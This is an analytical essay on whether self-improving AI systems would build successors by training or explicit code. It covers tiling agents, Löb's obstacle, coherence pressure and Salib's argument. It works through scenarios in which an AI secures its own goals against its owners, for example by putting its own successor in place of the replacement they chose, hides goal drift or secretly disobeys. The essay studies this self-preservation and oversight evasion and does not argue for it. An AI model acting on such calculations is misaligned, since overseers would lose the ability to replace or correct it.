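Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it approves of building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to *Tiling Agents*, if every agent reasons from the same axioms, a maker can trust its successor when it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

Suppose a maker acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms. It can't work out all the successor's decisions in advance, since the point of a better successor is that it will think of things the maker can't. So it has to argue in general terms:

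1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

The maker can't prove step 2, even though it looks harmless. The successor reasons from the maker's own axioms, so the maker would have to prove that its own proofs are always right. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could do this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2. The maker can prove that the proofs of a successor with weaker axioms are right, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

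Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings. They left the case of agents that reason with probabilities largely open, and Yudkowsky said the work was very far from how a realistic AI would operate. One commenter doubted it would ever be relevant because there are so many other ways to model a self-improving AI, such as a chess program that keeps whichever settings win more games. AIDE² and similar systems have since supported that objection, because they improve in much the same way.

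Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later agent.

An explicit maximizer can fail this test even if its utility function never changes. In one standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or $45. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that recalculates will refuse. The agent therefore has a reason, before the toss, to rewrite itself so that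 it will pay.

Demski and colleagues study agents that avoid this by acting in whatever way they would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its behavior. But no practical AI could plan all its responses at once.

Another version decides one step at a time, and can settle for a worse result because it doubts its own other choices. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press has an 80% chance of being red, red is worth $4 on average and green is worth $2, so it presses red. The simplest proof for this version assumes that such cases don't occur. Demski and colleagues find that assumption unsatisfying and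 go on to try narrower ones.

An AI that wrote its successor as code could copy the objective exactly, but it would have only preliminary theory for predicting whether later generations would keep that objective.

### Would an incoherent AI want to become coherent?

All these proofs are about agents with consistent goals. Today's AI systems would first have to acquire consistent goals, and they may have no reason to.

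Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that incoherent agents are under some pressure to become coherent. An agent that notices it is wasting resources has an incentive to reform its preferences, and so do its makers. Coherent agents also have an advantage over incoherent competitors. Grace is replying to Shah, who pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. She accepts this, but argues that the pressure still applies if the preferences that actually produce the behaviour conflict.

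Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant just wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting the user's money and has a reason to change. It would not have that reason if it happened to want exactly this strange sequence of deals.

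Grace expects reform to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much as it was. If it was willing to trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated new desire. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

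An assistant's makers can respond to this pressure by training it to waste less money, without writing a utility function. Grace's argument therefore supports Omohundro's prediction about behaviour much more than his prediction about design.

Grace also doubts that a genuinely incoherent agent should, by its own values, want to become coherent. Suppose an agent is always willing to trade an apple for either $1 or $2, in either direction. Someone can sell it an apple for $2 and buy the apple back for $1. To us, it has lost a dollar. But the agent values both $1 and $2 at exactly one apple, so it's hard to say that it has lost anything it cares about. Its valuations could justify paying to become more coherent, but they could equally justify paying to become less coherent.

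In practice, people with inconsistent preferences don't treat everything as equally good, and they often try to resolve the contradictions they notice. AI systems may do the same. If they do, their motive probably comes from dispositions they learned in training, since the money-pump argument alone doesn't seem to give them one.

### Choosing a successor without stable preferences

It isn't obvious what it means for such an agent to prefer one successor over another. One practical test is whether it picks the same design in every run, regardless of how the question is worded or the options are ordered.

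The maker that ranks apples, pears and quinces differently from run to run has no firm preference about its successor's objective, because the fruit it wants the successor to collect keeps changing. But in every run it might want a successor that is good at trading and doesn't waste money, which would be a firm preference for competence.

That counts in favour of training. An explicit maximizer needs an objective, so the maker would have to settle the disagreement before finishing one. If it instead copies its own weights and trains the copy further, the disagreement can carry over. The maker could try to avoid the choice by writing an objective like "do what my maker would approve of", but the successor would then need a trained model to predict that approval, which would put much of the objective back in the weights.

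Some AI safety writers think intelligent systems will never become maximizers. In their view, an intelligent system has many values that influence it in different situations, and turning itself into a maximizer of one simple function would go against most of those values. One of these writers says he would refuse a pill that turned him into such a maximizer.

Critics reply that an agent can refuse to rewrite itself as a maximizer and still build one. Humans aren't very coherent, and they are building AI systems with designs quite unlike their own. If those systems are somewhat more coherent than people, and their successors are more coherent still, the chain could end in a maximizer without any agent rewriting itself.

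The evidence on inheritance supports part of this reply, because averaging and selection can make each generation more consistent than the last. On their own, though, they still produce only a network. For the chain to produce an explicit maximizer, an AI would have to add a coded objective. It could do this by building a plan-scoring loop around a trained model, rather than programming a mind from nothing. Such a loop may be inefficient, but only one AI in the chain would need to build it.

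### The option of building nothing

Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reasons not to, because a more capable system with different goals would be as dangerous to its AI maker as to people.

The AI might hope to avoid the danger by reusing its own objective. Salib imagines an AI that people trained by rewarding it for every paper clip it made. If it trains a successor with a copy of that reward, the successor gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, so the two AIs compete for metal. The AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared reward, but it may never have learned to care about the reward. If it made its clips by bending metal, it might have come to value bending. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. An AI that values bending would see that successor as a dangerous failure, even though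 it does better by the reward.

The AI's actual goals are spread across its weights, and it would have to decode them before it could pass them on reliably. Aligning a successor would therefore be roughly as hard for the AI as aligning the AI was for people. Salib limits the point about unreadable goals to current machine learning, so the argument is weaker for other kinds of successor.

He then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved system. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since ordinary filmgoers can do it, and alignment is the hardest. A roughly human-level AI would therefore understand the risk before it could prevent it, and would decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at that point, at least if the AIs get to decide.

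AI progress hasn't levelled off so far, and AI agents train new models when told to, but this is only weak evidence against Salib. Laboratories would have kept improving AI in any case, and the agents in RSI Arena and Athanor were training models much smaller than themselves, which posed no threat to them.

### Ways around Salib's argument

Aligning a successor may be easier if each one is only slightly more capable than its maker. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an agent that can do research tasks that would take a person 12 months. That agent builds one that can do 24-month tasks, which builds the next. The maker could run many copies of itself to grade work that it couldn't do alone. It could also test its successor on problems whose answers it already knows, such as forecasting events that have already happened. Each generation might also reuse the training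 recipe that worked on it.

Commenters objected that this plan assumes the AI is trustworthy at the start. They also doubted the graders would be good enough, because training rewards whatever looks right to a grader. In one early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball and fooled the human graders.

Small steps also need to be very safe, because there are more of them. If one big step preserves the AI's goals with a probability of 0.7, ten small steps do better only if each preserves them with a probability above about 0.965. At 0.95 per step, the probability that the goals survive all ten steps is about 0.6.

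An AI could also train a copy of its own weights a little further, test the copy, and delete it if its goals have changed. Shared weights help to pass on traits, but further training can change behaviour a lot, as it did in the versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow material. A copy whose goals had changed would have a reason to hide the change from its maker.

An AI can postpone the choice between training and code by making improvements that don't change its weights. For example, computing a × (b + c) gives the same answer as a × b + a × c with one fewer multiplication, and an AI can prove this, apart from rounding errors. Faster code and better chips can also make a network more useful without any training. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but suggests that even speed could change an AI's priorities, because a mind running much faster than the world around it faces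 different problems.

Only AIs that accept Salib's argument would hold back because of it. If cautious AIs stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the successors. One reader suggested that an AI with a simple goal could more easily make sure its successor shared that goal, so an AI that wanted only paper clips might go ahead while one with humanlike values held back. Another reader doubted that simplicity would help much, since the hard part may be reliably giving a successor any chosen goal.

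Even a cautious AI might risk building a successor that doesn't share its goals if it expected people to replace it anyway. Suppose it values a future shaped by its goals at 1 and any other future at 0. If there is a 90% chance that its owners will replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals, doing nothing is worth 0.1. If it could instead put its own successor in that model's place, with a 70% chance that the successor shares its goals, doing so would be worth 0.7.

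Salib thinks that AIs might agree to hold back from improving themselves, because there would be few of them at first, exact copies could predict each other's decisions, and AIs might prove their intentions by showing each other their code. He admits that the last method works only if the other AI can understand the code. An explicit maximizer could point to its objective, while a trained network could share only billions of unexplained numbers. An AI that expected to bargain with rivals would therefore have an extra reason to want a readable successor.

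### Would an AI abandon deep learning?

Salib's argument can also support writing an explicit maximizer. If an AI avoids training a successor because it couldn't read the successor's goals, it has a reason to look for a design whose goals it can read.

One commenter on Salib's argument doubted that an AI would make this switch. If acting like an expected-utility maximizer were the best way to act, the commenter argued, a very capable network would presumably already do so. If it weren't, the commenter saw no clear reason why a readable design would be a better way to build a mind. The commenter appealed to the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that the brain acquires most of its abilities through one general learning method and has few specialised built-in parts. By analogy, the commenter suggested, a mind assembled from hand-designed modules would be less efficient than a trained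 one.

The history of computer vision supports the commenter on performance. But an AI choosing a successor also cares about what the successor will do with its abilities. It might accept a less efficient design to know the successor's objective, provided the successor could still compete with trained rivals.

### A worked choice

A simple calculation shows what this decision depends on. Suppose an AI gets a value of 1 if it ends up with a competitive successor that shares its goals, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are invented because nobody has measured them.

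If the AI trains its successor, the successor is certain to be competitive and keeps the AI's goals with a probability of 0.7. If the AI writes the successor as code, the successor keeps the written objective with a probability of 0.99. But this helps only if the objective says what the AI really wants, which has a probability of *q*, and the program is competitive, which has a probability of *w*. Treating these as independent gives

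value of training = 0.7

value of code = 0.99 × q × w

Code is the better choice if *q* × *w* is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. If *q* and *w* are both 0.9, code is worth about 0.80 and the AI should write a program. If both are 0.8, code is worth about 0.63 and the AI should train a network. If *w* is 0.7, training is slightly better even when the objective is perfect.

| Chance that training keeps the goals | Chance that code keeps the objective | Code wins if q × w is above |
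|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Raising the reliability of code from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result, so for a single successor it matters little whether the AI can prove that the objective will survive. But an AI would have much less reason to write an explicit maximizer if researchers found a way to train successors that kept their makers' goals 90% of the time.

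A longer horizon favours code. Over five generations, the original goals survive training with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, while a coded objective survives with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.95. The AI has to get the objective right only once, so code is the better choice whenever *q* × *w* is above about 0.18, where *w* is now the chance that the coded line stays competitive throughout. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this point about accumulating risk. It matters only to an AI that cares about its distant descendants, and such an AI could also train one or two more generations and leave the switch to code to them.

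Near misses favour training, because a trained successor that doesn't fully share its maker's goals may still share many of them. If that outcome is worth 0.5, training is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, and *q* × *w* has to be above about 0.86 for writing a maximizer to be the better choice. A slightly wrong written objective could be worth less than 0.5, since a thorough search tends to find cases where the objective differs from what its author intended.

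The AI can also test whether a program is competitive before relying on it. If the program turns out to be too weak, the AI can go back to training, so trying to write it gains

w × (0.99 × q − 0.7) − cost of trying

If *q* is 0.9 and the chance of producing a competitive program is only 10%, the attempt is worthwhile as long as what the AI gives up to make it is worth less than about 0.019 on the same scale. An AI with a reliable way to state its goals should therefore experiment with code even if it expects to fail. *q* is harder to test, because the AI has to know what it wants to check whether the objective is right.

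Today *w* is high for small games and close to zero for a general-purpose program written entirely as code. Putting trained parts around a coded objective would raise *w* but lower *q*, because the objective would then depend on what those parts had learned. *q* is probably already low for current models, because their stated preferences are unreliable.

An AI may also have no goals beyond doing its assigned task well. It then has no other goals to preserve in its successor, so it will choose whichever method gives the best results for the money.

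### Constraints from outside

An AI today wouldn't be free to act on such a calculation. Laboratories decide what it should build, and in the experiments so far they have specified either a trained model or a program. An AI would have more freedom to choose if a laboratory asked for the best possible system of any kind, or let AI agents set the research direction themselves. It could also choose for itself if it could secretly disobey, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A laboratory might ask for an explicit objective if its customers or a government insisted on being able to read one.

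Existing equipment also favours training a network. The chips in AI data centres are good at doing huge numbers of similar multiplications at once, which is what neural networks need. A large program full of separate rules would leave much of that capacity idle. Existing software constrains the choice less, because coding agents can already replace it, as GLM-5.3 did in RSI Arena.

Chips take longer to replace. Salib notes that an AI that wanted better hardware might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would make the AI easier to notice. This constraint wouldn't apply to a program efficient enough to run on ordinary processors, and it barely affects a mixed design, because most of the computing still goes into trained networks.

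Competition makes delay risky. Suppose that writing a coded successor takes six months longer than training one, and that each month brings a 5% chance that a rival gets so far ahead that the successor no longer matters. The chance of avoiding this for six months is 0.95^6, or about 0.74. That lowers the value of code to about 0.73 × *q* × *w*, so *q* × *w* now has to be above 0.96 for code to be the better choice. With a delay of seven months, training is better even if the objective and the program are both perfect.

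This pressure would ease if one developer were far ahead, if the leading developers agreed on a common pace, or if AI agents could do the extra six months of work in a few days. At a 5% monthly risk, a three-day delay adds about half a percentage point of risk, and the break-even point for *q* × *w* returns to about 0.71.
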